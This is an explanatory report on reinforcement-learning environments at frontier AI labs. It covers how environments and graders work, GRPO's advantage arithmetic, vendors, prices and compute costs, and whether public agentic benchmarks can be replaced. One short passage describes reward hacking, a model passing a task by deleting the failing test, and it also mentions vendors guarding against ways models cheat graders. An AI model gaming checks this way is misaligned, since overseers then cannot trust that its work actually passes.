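# Commercial and in-house reinforcement-learning environments at frontier AI labs, and whether public agentic evaluation suites are replaceable

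## What is an RL environment, and what would make a public evaluation suite replaceable?

A reinforcement-learning (RL) environment is a simulated setting in which an AI model practises tasks such as repairing software, looking up financial figures or filling in a spreadsheet. Developers of large language models use these environments to train agents, which are models that use tools to carry out work over many steps. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models (e.g., Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), build many environments themselves and buy others from vendors.

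A public agentic evaluation suite is a published set of environments, tasks and scoring programs for measuring how well agents do multi-step work. Two well-known examples are SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real software, and Terminal-Bench, which tests how well they work at the command line. The same files can also be used to train models, so some people in AI safety worry that publishing a suite gives labs material for making agents more capable. A common reply is that labs can already buy or build the same thing. Assessing that reply requires knowing how the training works and what would count as "the same thing".

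### The training loop

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They distinguish the environment from the tasks inside it. The environment is the actions open to the model (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or the state of a simulated application. A task is a prompt that gives the model a goal, plus a grader that scores the attempt using software tests, a comparison with a known answer, or a second model that judges the work against a rubric. People in the industry use these words loosely, and the line between the two is fuzzy. One copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often holds just one, because setting up another repository is fairly cheap.

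Training then runs as a loop:

1. The training software picks a task, starts a fresh copy of its environment and gives the model the prompt.
2. The model takes an action, for example a command that lists the files in a folder. The environment returns the result, and the model chooses its next action in the light of it.
3. The attempt ends when the model submits its work or runs out of time or text. One complete attempt is a rollout.
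4. The grader scores the rollout. The score is the reward, often simply 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. Once the model has made several rollouts of the same task, the software compares their rewards and changes the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the actions in the better rollouts become more probable.

At full scale the loop uses a great many tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, a company that released its first open-weight model that year, describes a run of more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs. Reflection began with several million tasks from open-source collections, vendors and its own pipelines, and cut them to nearly one million. The median rollout took around 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour, and roughly one training step in five used at least one rollout that had lasted over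 six hours. Reflection let slow rollouts continue while it updated the weights, because waiting for every rollout to finish would have left expensive hardware idle.

### A repository with a failing test

Suppose an open-source date library returns the wrong weekday for 29 February. A user reports the bug, and a maintainer fixes the code and adds a test that would have caught the error. To turn this into a task, a builder takes the repository from before the fix and uses the bug report as the prompt. The maintainer's test becomes part of the grader, and the fix serves as a reference solution, which proves the task is possible.

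In a rollout, the model might search the code for the weekday function, write a short script that reproduces the error, change two lines, run the tests it can see and submit the change. The grader applies that change to a clean copy of the repository. It checks that the new test, which failed before, now passes (a "fail-to-pass" test), and that older tests that already passed still pass ("pass-to-pass" tests). The older tests catch changes that fix the leap-year bug but break something else.

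*SWE-bench* (2023) applied this recipe to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, had at least one fail-to-pass test and passed other filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that Reflection makes many of its training tasks in much the same way. Its software agents start from a past change to a repository, rebuild the code as it was, write a grader and confirm that the grader fails before the change and passes after it. Benchmark and training tasks of this kind have the same parts, although Reflection then runs further checks on its tasks, for instance that the prompt mentions everything the tests require.

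In practice, the package is a small folder. The documentation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Harbor RL* shows that it contains an instruction, a recipe for building the container in which the agent works, a test script and a solution. Such a folder has at least three uses.

The simplest use of an RL environment is as a benchmark. The tester runs a model on each task without updating its weights and reports the pass rate, which is the share of rollouts that succeed.

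The folder can equally feed reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that offers a training service, publishes a script that downloads the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and trains a model on them, with the test results as rewards. A companion script evaluates a model on the same 89 tasks. (Anyone who ran the first and then the second would learn little about the model's general skill, because the model would already have practised on the exam.)

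Finally, the folder can yield transcripts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded text. The tools in Harbor's *SFT* include a filter that exports only successful attempts. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, ten times on a selection of repository tasks, kept the 6,548 rollouts whose changes passed the tests, and trained the model on them for one pass. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, rose from about 11% to about 20%. The model's main fault before training was badly formed commands, so some of the gain probably came from better formatting rather than better debugging. The transcripts can also come from another model. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and a weaker "student" trained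 only on the successful attempts.

Suite publishers do not always intend all of this. Terminal-Bench's makers write in Harbor's *Motivation* that they were surprised to see others use the benchmark to run reinforcement learning and generate training transcripts. By the time Terminal-Bench (2025) announced version 2.0 that November, they had rebuilt its surrounding software to support both uses.

### Why the model has to fail sometimes

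Step 5 of the loop involves a comparison, and this limits which tasks are any use for reinforcement learning. The clearest way to see it is through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and of which Reflection used a variant in 2026. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO dispenses with this second model. It has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The advantage of rollout *i*, a number that determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from what it did in that rollout, is

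**advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards**

A positive advantage makes the actions in a rollout more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Take a group of eight rollouts on the leap-year bug, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

| Passes out of 8 | Pass rate (also the mean reward) | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
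|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | no passes | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 | 0 | no fails |

With two passes, for instance, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6) ÷ 8, or about 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each fail gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. In the top and bottom rows, where all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The software then sets every advantage to zero, and the weights do not change.

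Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a result about the rows in between. When rewards are 0 or 1 and *k* of *G* rollouts pass, the update for that task is the average direction of the passes minus the average direction of the fails, multiplied by √(k(G − k)) ÷ G. That multiplier is the standard deviation in the table. It is largest when the group splits evenly and shrinks towards zero as the group gets closer to all passing or all failing. A lone success gets a large advantage (+2.65), but the multiplier for its group is smaller than for an evenly split one.

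A group whose rollouts all get the same result uses computing time without producing an update. If the model's true pass rate on a task is *p*, the chance of this happening in a group of *G* rollouts is p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight contains no success about 85% of the time, compared with about 27% for a group of 64. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) draws extra tasks and discards those on which the whole group passed or failed, until the batch is full.

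Buyers of environments use rules of thumb based on the same arithmetic. Several people interviewed by Barber and Denain wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A pass rate of zero may also mean the task is impossible. One interviewee would still keep some unsolved tasks, since a model may start to solve them later in training. The same interviewee might drop a task once its pass rate reached about 70%.

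A suite's training value therefore depends on which model is being trained. A suite that the best model solves every time gives that model no reinforcement-learning signal, but it may suit a weaker model at another company. Supervised training is less restricted because it needs only one good transcript, which a stronger model can provide, so even a task that the student model never solves can improve it.

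Both methods depend on the grader being right. If a model passes by deleting the failing test, the update reinforces deleting tests. This is reward hacking, and it is one reason a model may learn quite different things from two environments that look alike.

### What "replaceable" means

Concern about publishing evaluation details predates the market for environments. In 2023 ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, explained in *Managing risks of our own work* why it had withheld transcripts and other details from a report on what language-model agents could do. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early agent program, had cited a published description of the group's tests as an inspiration. ARC Evals thought somebody would probably have built a similar program soon anyway, and pointed out that LangChain, another tool for building agents, had appeared earlier and independently.

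That last argument concerns the counterfactual effect of publishing, which is the difference between what happens if a suite is published and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a lab trains on a newly published suite, and its agent's pass rate on held-out tasks (tasks kept out of training) rises six percentage points, from 40% to 46%. If the lab would otherwise have bought similar tasks and reached 45% in the same month, the counterfactual effect is one point. If it would have reached 46% six months later, the effect is a six-month head start.

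A public evaluation suite is replaceable for a given lab if, without it, the lab would have got equivalent training value from another source at about the same time. A substitute might produce weaker agents or arrive late. Being able to pay for a substitute is also not enough, because a lab with ample money might never have thought to commission tasks for the skill in question. The answer may differ between a frontier lab with a large budget and a small company that relies on free material.

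A public evaluation suite can serve several purposes, though people often discuss it as one thing. In the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, the original poster argues that a benchmark is valuable to anyone building an AI researcher because it shows where the system needs improvement. One commenter suggests that labs already have plenty of internal benchmarks, so a public one mainly informs everybody else. Another recalls an argument that a certain benchmark was of limited use for training because it covered only a small part of its field. A lab might be able to replace a suite for one of these purposes but not another, so three of them need separate treatment.

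A suite can serve as **training material**, through either reinforcement learning on its tasks or imitation of successful transcripts. For this use, a replacement is any other set of tasks that would have improved the model as much. Whether one exists depends on how good the suite's tasks are and whether they exercise a skill that the rest of the training pool lacks, as well as on how many there are. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, while Reflection trained on nearly a million.

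Labs use evaluation suites to check whether a change to training has worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* tracks the model on a fixed group of benchmarks during the run; on one of them, DeepSWE, the pass rate rose from 35% about four-fifths of the way through to 41% at the end. Such measurements are reliable only if the model has not trained on the answers, so Reflection searched its training tasks for near-copies of evaluation tasks and removed those it found. A lab that trains on a suite can no longer rely on it to measure its own models. Another trustworthy test could replace a public suite for this purpose, and a private one may be enough when a lab is choosing between two versions of its own model. To compare its model with a competitor's, the lab needs results for both on the same test.

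A published suite also gives researchers, managers and investors a score to raise, which may draw effort towards one skill and away from others. Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy considered a similar effect when preparing to pay for better measurements of language models and agents. One concern listed in Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023) is that such work might demonstrate commercial uses and attract investment. Cotra thought the benefits outweighed this risk, and 25 of the 30 specialists in AI risk who answered the survey were positive or leaned positive. Attention alone may have mattered in the case of Auto-GPT, whose creator had read a description but received no tasks or graders. Whether a lab could buy equivalent tasks has little bearing on this effect, which depends on whether the same people would have turned to the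 same skill at about the same time if nobody had published the suite.

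## Who sells environments to frontier labs, and on what terms?

A lab that wants tasks like those in a public suite can approach many sellers. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies founded to sell RL environments. Almost all were young startups with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. They compete with much larger firms that became known for selling human-labelled data and now also sell environments. One company, Prime Intellect, gives environments away on a public hub.

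### Specialist startups

The simplest product is a copy of a website. Kourabi and Patel describe vendors that hire overseas developers to rebuild the interface of a site such as DoorDash, a food-delivery service. The vendors sell the copy to labs, whose agents can then practise ordering meals without placing real orders. OpenAI bought hundreds of these sites while developing ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user.

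Copies of office software take more work because a usable imitation of Slack (a workplace messaging program) or Salesforce (a system for managing customer records) has to respond sensibly when an agent does something odd. Once a vendor has built several, it can link them in a single task. For example, a programming task might start in a code editor and change halfway through, when a simulated colleague asks for a different feature on the imitation Slack.

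Fleet sells copies of this kind. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the startup was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of around $750 million, more than seven times its previous one. Its annualised revenue had grown from $1 million late in the previous year to more than $60 million. Fleet calculates annualised revenue by multiplying its latest quarter by four, so actual sales that quarter were about $15 million, and a few large orders could account for much of the growth.

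Bespoke Labs builds simulations of whole companies, including large codebases, server logs, support tickets, and email and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). They are meant to train agents on jobs that last hours or days and involve finding the relevant information. The company's backers include the investment firms Wing VC and 8VC, Google DeepMind's Jeff Dean, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so some of its investors work for companies that might buy its products.

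Mechanize concentrates on software engineering tasks. Any lab can build such tasks from public GitHub repositories, so vendors pay for private repositories. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation from November 2026, reports that vendors spend huge sums on companies' code. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired defunct startups mainly for their private repositories. Private code is also attractive for training because a model is less likely to have already seen the fix.

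A few startups sell tools instead of finished environments. HUD, for example, provides software that wraps an existing program, such as a browser or a game, in a container so that an agent can operate it. The software records every action, which helps with debugging and produces transcripts for later training.

The number of sellers is a poor guide to how much usable material they offer. A researcher at one lab told Barber and Denain that there are good reasons to train on website clones, but that the clones are usually buggy, useless copies thrown together by an AI model.

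### Data-labelling firms

Surge, Mercor, Turing and Handshake each have a large pool of people with professional skills, which most startups lack. Many firms of this type began as recruitment or job-matching businesses, then found that labs would pay more for access to doctors, lawyers and accountants who could write and mark training tasks.

Labs need human experts for work that software tests can't judge, such as whether a presentation is persuasive. ChinaTalk describes how a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and then hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric and grade sample decks. The lab receives the program, the tasks and the rubric, which a judging model can apply. In other fields, contractors also write reference solutions or grade the model's attempts themselves. They usually work on a project for at least three months, part time or full time.

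One founder told Barber and Denain that data-labelling firms are appealing because "they have the guys". These firms can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire, and their fee also covers supervision and quality checks. The division between them and the startups is loose, though. For example, Kourabi and Patel name Turing as a company focused on website copies.

The data-labelling firms are far bigger than the specialists. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion in January 2026. Handshake's annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by August, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a TechCrunch report. These totals cover every kind of data the firms sell.

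### Open hubs and software owners

Prime Intellect, by contrast, helps customers train their own agents and runs the Environments Hub, where developers share environments openly. *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, compares the hub to GitHub. Prime Intellect also offers bounties for environments it wants, including versions of well-known benchmarks. A lab can use this material without signing a contract, but its competitors can use it too.

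Companies that own the software being imitated are another possible source of environments. Salesforce, for example, knows the quirks of its own product better than anyone imitating it. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's partnerships with the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think the partners probably help build environments or tasks, but the terms are private.

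Other owners restrict automated access to their products. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocks most agents from its site. Google has tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy. Google also needs copies less than other labs do, because it already owns the email, document and spreadsheet programs that they pay vendors to imitate.

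### Mercor

Mercor has the fullest public accounts of any vendor. It began in 2023 as a hiring platform that used AI to match people with jobs. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) puts its network at more than five million experts, who write tasks and the graders for them. Mercor also publishes benchmarks of professional work under the name APEX.

In July 2026 Cory Weinberg and Julia Hornstein of The Information reported from financial documents that Mercor had $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it (about $560 million) came from companies that make foundation models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer labs such as Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab.

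Larger figures for Mercor also circulate, because the press often quotes annualised revenue, which projects a recent month or quarter over a full year. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates these for Mercor:

| Measure | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue received | All of 2025 | about $360 million (implied by the 70% rise) |
| Gross revenue received | January to June 2026 | $614 million |
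| Annualised revenue | End of 2025 | $760 million |
| Annualised revenue | June 2026 | $2 billion |
| Annualised revenue | End of October 2026 | $3 billion |

Mercor pays about two-thirds of this money to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese-language summary of the report in The Information. That leaves roughly $200 million of first-half revenue for its own staff and all its other costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and rose to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor forecasts 46% for 2027.

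None of these figures separates environments from the rest of the business. Mercor also earns revenue when a lawyer grades a chatbot's answers or a doctor writes an example answer, and neither task involves a simulated workplace. The $614 million is therefore the most Mercor could have earned from environments in those six months, and the true amount may be much lower.

Mercor's purchase of Deeptune suggests that it wanted more of the software side. Deeptune, a New York startup, had rebuilt hundreds of business applications over two years and supplied environments to frontier labs and to Mercor. In March 2026 it raised $43 million in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody also invested personally, and later said he had done so mainly with a possible acquisition in mind. Mercor announced the deal on 9 July without disclosing the price. Foody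 argued that reinforcement learning can now teach a model almost any task that someone can define and score, so the shortage is of environments to train in. Mercor can now sell the simulated applications together with the tasks and graders that run in them.

On 10 November 2026, the combined company, Mercor, announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion (CNA, 2026). Its valuation thirteen months earlier was about $10 billion. Investors in the round included Benchmark, Felicis and the chipmaker Nvidia.

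#### Dependence on a few customers

Mercor's most obvious weakness is its reliance on AI labs, which Hornstein pointed out in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear* on the day the revenue figures came out. Mercor lost a large customer's business in the spring, after the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed on 30 March 2026 to have stolen four terabytes of its data. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Meta paused its contracts within days, reportedly out of concern that the breach had exposed how labs develop their models. As of July, Meta had not resumed work with Mercor.

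Scale AI was once among the largest suppliers to the labs, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta then absorbed most of the company. According to Kourabi and Patel, several other labs largely stopped buying from Scale because they did not want Meta to see which data they were requesting. This opened much of that business to Scale's competitors.

Mercor plans to rely less on the labs. In projections prepared for investors, it expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, compared with about 91% in the first half of 2026. Its fundraising material lists financial firms such as Citi and Ramp as customers.

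#### Sales to Chinese developers

Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also intends to open an office in Asia and win more model developers there as customers, including Chinese ones. The article cites two people with knowledge of the plan.

ChinaTalk obtained data showing that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba, and it cites a Forbes report that China provided 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Куликова's Russian summary of a later Forbes article, reports that Foody confirmed having Chinese customers but said they provided less than 1% of revenue. The two percentages may refer to different periods. Even the higher one amounts to less than $13 million for the quarter.

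Other vendors sell more to China. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that supply Chinese labs. One of them, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annualised revenue from China. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* gives an industry estimate that the six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, again on data of all kinds. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China but has placed few limits on this trade.

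The founders of Micro1 and Scale have criticised Mercor's Chinese business. Fenkell (2026), writing for Scale in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, says the company has turned down revenue rather than sell to Chinese labs. Foody denies that Mercor is helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. All three companies compete for the same American customers, who presumably prefer suppliers that don't work for their rivals.

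### Exclusive and shared sales

Kourabi and Patel found that most of the startups they name keep their environments private and supply them under exclusive contracts, which stop the vendor from selling the same environment to anyone else. Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that an exclusive contract costs four or five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell to other labs.

Those numbers help explain why small vendors accept exclusivity. A startup with three customers could sell the same environment to all three for three times the shared price, but a single exclusive sale would bring in four or five times that price. A firm with ten interested customers would earn more by selling to all of them.

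The larger firms do sell the same product to several customers, and the trade calls it "off-the-shelf" data. The vendor pays the experts once, and each further sale costs almost nothing. Micro1 earns a gross margin of 80–90% on data it can sell to several customers, according to Inc. Russia, compared with Mercor's 33% across its whole business. Vendors also have a reason to sell quickly, because as models improve, an environment becomes too easy to teach them much, and eventually a lab can have a model produce something similar.

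For the higher price, a lab gets some secrecy about its training and a head start over competitors. The protection is only partial, because a vendor that has spent months finding the ways a model can cheat a grader will guard against them in the next version it builds, whoever the customer is. Surge advertises environments from "the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". ChinaTalk also reports that Chinese labs have sought out the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, since a leading lab's purchase is a sign that a product is worth training on.

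Even if one lab can buy a set of tasks to replace a public suite, another may not be able to. If the first lab has paid for exclusivity, the second must commission its own version and wait for it, whereas both can use a public suite from the day of its release.

### How labs buy

Contracts tend to be short. Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted contract values per quarter, usually in six or seven figures, so a vendor may need to persuade its customers to renew several times a year.

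Labs differ in who buys environments. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reports that individual teams or even researchers often make their own contracts with data startups, while OpenAI handles its suppliers through a central data team. At Google DeepMind, researchers in separate teams also buy the environments, and they have mostly wanted coding and computer-use tasks, especially ones related to machine learning.

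When teams at a lab buy their own tasks, the lab gets tasks for a skill only if someone there thinks of the skill and has a budget. They can get the idea from a published suite.

Anthropic has tried an unusually large number of suppliers. Kourabi and Patel believe it works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a startup's first customer, and sometimes advises on how to build the environments. It also appears to require most vendors to use particular software frameworks for the sandboxes where agents run, which makes many suppliers easier to manage. Kourabi and Patel infer that Anthropic wants environments to become a commodity, with many interchangeable sellers and falling prices. They say OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall.

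Vendors learn little about what happens after delivery. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or to produce transcripts for imitation, the founder said the question would be "pretty hard to answer". An employee at another startup estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. But labs can keep using a product after it has served its original purpose. They buy website copies once and reuse them for later models, and they use recordings of old attempts in other stages of training.

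A vendor's sales figures are weak evidence of training value, because they show only that someone at a lab expected an environment to help. Usually only the lab knows whether the model improved, and by how much.

### Can these firms keep their advantage?

Investors expect the market for environments to grow for years. Marco Mascorro, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told Fortune (2026) that models increasingly learn by acting in simulated settings instead of from human-annotated data, and that Deeptune's platform made this possible for top labs. Fortune also quoted a forecast that the global reinforcement-learning market will grow from about $11.6 billion in 2025 to more than $90 billion in 2034. That forecast evidently covers far more than environments for language models, since Mercor, one of the largest vendors, took in only about $360 million in 2025 from everything it sold.

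Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* argues that the best environment companies resemble applied research groups. It says that writing the code is rarely the hard part, and that a team with good judgement, good data and fast research should be able to stay ahead because these are scarcer. Wing led Bespoke Labs' most recent funding round and stands to gain if this argument is right.

Palazzolo's article in The Information takes the opposite view, that the startups appear to have no "moat" (an advantage competitors cannot easily copy) and that their boom may soon pass. Because labs sign many small contracts with many suppliers, a new company can reach $10 million in annualised revenue fairly quickly. Fleet's rapid growth fits that pattern, and the next newcomer may grow just as fast at Fleet's expense. Labs have at times cut their spending on outside data. In another article, Palazzolo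 describes data-labelling firms as important to AI developers but not indispensable, and reports that the Australian firm Appen has turned increasingly to Chinese customers. Labs are also hiring their own environment builders.

The doubt seems better founded for software copies than for expert-written tasks. Dozens of companies can imitate a website, and a lab dissatisfied with one copy can order another. The founders who spoke to Barber and Denain had more trouble producing tasks in bulk without lowering their quality. One said finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard, and another could have sold more by making good tasks faster. A lab can probably get a copy of Slack soon, but it may wait considerably longer for several hundred accounting tasks whose graders a model cannot fool.

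## How much do labs spend, and what does an environment cost?

The most quoted figure for spending on RL environments is $1 billion. Barber and Denain take it from a September 2025 article in The Information, which reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may never have approved that sum, or may not have found enough environments worth buying, so the figure indicates the scale it was considering rather than what it spent.

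### How strong is the evidence on totals?

OpenAI reportedly had a data budget of about $1 billion for 2025. A budget is firmer evidence than a discussion, but this one covered human experts as well as environments, so the amount for environments alone must have been smaller. Later figures come mainly from the sellers:

| Company | Amount | Period | What it covers | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
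| Anthropic (buyer) | over $1 billion | Year from September 2025 | Environments | Press report of discussions |
| OpenAI (buyer) | about $1 billion | 2025 | Human experts and environments | Press report of a budget |
| Mercor (seller) | about $560 million | January to June 2026 | All work for makers of foundation models | Financial documents seen by reporters |
| Fleet (seller) | about $15 million | One quarter | Sales to all customers | A person with knowledge of its funding talks |

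The Information's figure for Mercor is the best evidence of what labs actually pay. It is gross revenue, which is the right measure here because labs' payments include the contractors' share. But the figure covers more than environments and combines payments from several labs. The Information's figure for Fleet is much smaller, but it reflects spending on environments more closely because Fleet's sales are mostly or entirely environments.

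Judging roughly by the contract sizes people were quoting in early 2026, the $1 billion looks high. Kourabi and Patel believed in January 2026 that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies. If twelve vendors each had a contract worth $5 million a quarter, Anthropic would spend $240 million a year. To reach $1 billion, each contract would have to be worth almost $21 million a quarter, well above the six or seven figures that Barber and Denain's interviewees described as usual. Anthropic could still have reached that total by placing several contracts with each vendor, or a few very large orders with firms such as Surge and Mercor.

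Anthropic filed its IPO prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Press accounts have focused on computing costs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the company's main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, and gives no separate figure for environments or other purchased data. Anthropic presumably counts environments as research and development, along with researchers' pay and the computing used for training.

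The accounts do give a loose upper limit on environment spending. Reuters, in The Business Times' *Surging revenue, widening losses and a sweeping AI vision*, reported from an earlier draft that Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The remaining $5.32 billion covered salaries, data, partner fees and everything else, so spending $1 billion a year on environments would have taken nearly a fifth of it. Anthropic grew quickly in 2026 and could have afforded that more easily by then, but this doesn't show that it spent the money.

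### What vendors charge

Prices are better documented than totals, although most come from a small number of people.

| Item | Typical price | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | One interviewee |
| Single task | $200–$2,000 | Several interviewees |
| Unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 (rare) | One founder |
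| Quarterly contract | $300,000–$500,000 | A researcher at a newer lab |
| Quarterly contract | often $1 million or more | One founder |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders |

Everything in the table except the website price comes from Barber and Denain's interviews. They interviewed nine people on calls and nine in writing. Four others checked the findings but didn't add to them. The 18 interviewees worked at environment startups, frontier labs and "neolabs" (newer AI developers), but Barber and Denain don't say how many came from each group. The interviewees are anonymous and quoted prices from experience, so outsiders can't check their answers against invoices.

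Of these prices, the range for single tasks has the widest support. Several interviewees agreed on it, including a startup founder and a researcher at a newer lab who said it matched their experience. The $300,000 figure for a complex product comes from one person's recollection. Kourabi and Patel don't explain how they arrived at $20,000 for a website. All these prices date from around the start of 2026, and tasks have probably become longer and harder since.

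A lab that wants to train a model on an office program has to pay for a copy of the program as well as the tasks. If a lab buys a $300,000 copy of Slack and commissions 300 tasks at $500 each, the tasks add $150,000, bringing the total to $450,000, or $1,500 per task. A $20,000 copy of a website with 200 tasks at the same rate would come to $600 per task. The cost of a good copy matters much less when spread over hundreds of tasks, and the lab can reuse the copy for later models.

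Coding tasks rarely need an expensive copy of this kind. At the usual prices, a $400,000 contract would buy 200 to 2,000 coding tasks.

Exclusivity may explain part of the tenfold range. A task that costs $400 when the vendor can sell it to anyone would cost $1,600–$2,000 with exclusive rights, and Barber and Denain don't separate exclusive from non-exclusive sales in their task prices. A lab that accepts non-exclusive tasks may therefore pay near the bottom of the range.

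Website copies seem to account for little of any billion-dollar budget. OpenAI bought hundreds of them for ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 would have cost $6 million and 900 would have cost $18 million. If a lab really spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on environments, most of the money must go to expert-written tasks, complex software copies or exclusive rights.

### How much computing does one task use?

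On top of a task's purchase price, a lab pays to run the model on expensive chips as it attempts the task many times during training. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that this computing would soon cost about $2,400 per task. All three work at Mechanize, which sells software engineering environments.

Their estimate multiplies four quantities:

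**compute cost per task = tokens per rollout × price per token × rollouts per group × number of uses**

A token is the unit in which language models read and write text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The essay contains enough detail to work out the cost both when it appeared, in August 2025, and a year later:

| | August 2025 | Forecast for a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per rollout | 100,000 | 500,000 |
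| Price per million tokens | $15 | $15 |
| Cost of one rollout | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Rollouts per group | 64 | 64 |
| Cost of one training run on the task | $96 | $480 |
| Times the lab uses the task | 5 | 5 |
| **Total compute per task** | **$480** | **$2,400** |

Each input involves a judgement. Attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks used about 20,000 tokens on average, but Erdil and colleagues found that newer training tasks used around 100,000. They raised this to 500,000 because Epoch AI had measured transcripts growing fivefold each year.

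The $15 per million tokens is what the AI company xAI charged customers for output from its model Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues use a retail price because a lab that uses its chips for training gives up the chance to sell the output those chips could have produced. The 64 rollouts come from their account of how DeepSeek trained its R1 model. They also assume five uses across research and production runs, which they call conservative.

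The total changes in proportion to each of these inputs. With 16 rollouts per group instead of 64, for example, it would be $600. The $2,400 figure was a forecast for about August 2026, but Barber and Denain cite it as though labs were already spending that much. The figure for when the essay was written was $480, which is the basis for its advice that it would be inefficient for labs to spend much less than about $500 on a task.

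Erdil and colleagues use the estimate to argue that labs should buy expensive tasks. Data and compute are complements, so each is worth more when a lab has plenty of the other. If training on a task uses $2,400 of compute, a lab that buys a $100 task instead of a $1,000 one saves $900 but may waste the $2,400. If the grader is faulty, for instance, the model could learn nothing useful however many attempts it makes. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task when training their flagship models, and would turn away from automatically generated tasks and cheap contract work.

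Mechanize sells the kind of carefully built task that the argument favours. The argument also doesn't show that a lab should spend similar amounts on data and compute. If the two are complements, a lab with more compute should generally spend more on data, but the right amount depends on how much better a $1,000 task trains a model than a $100 one, which the essay doesn't measure. A lab that could generate good tasks for $10 each would have no reason to pay more just because its chips were expensive.

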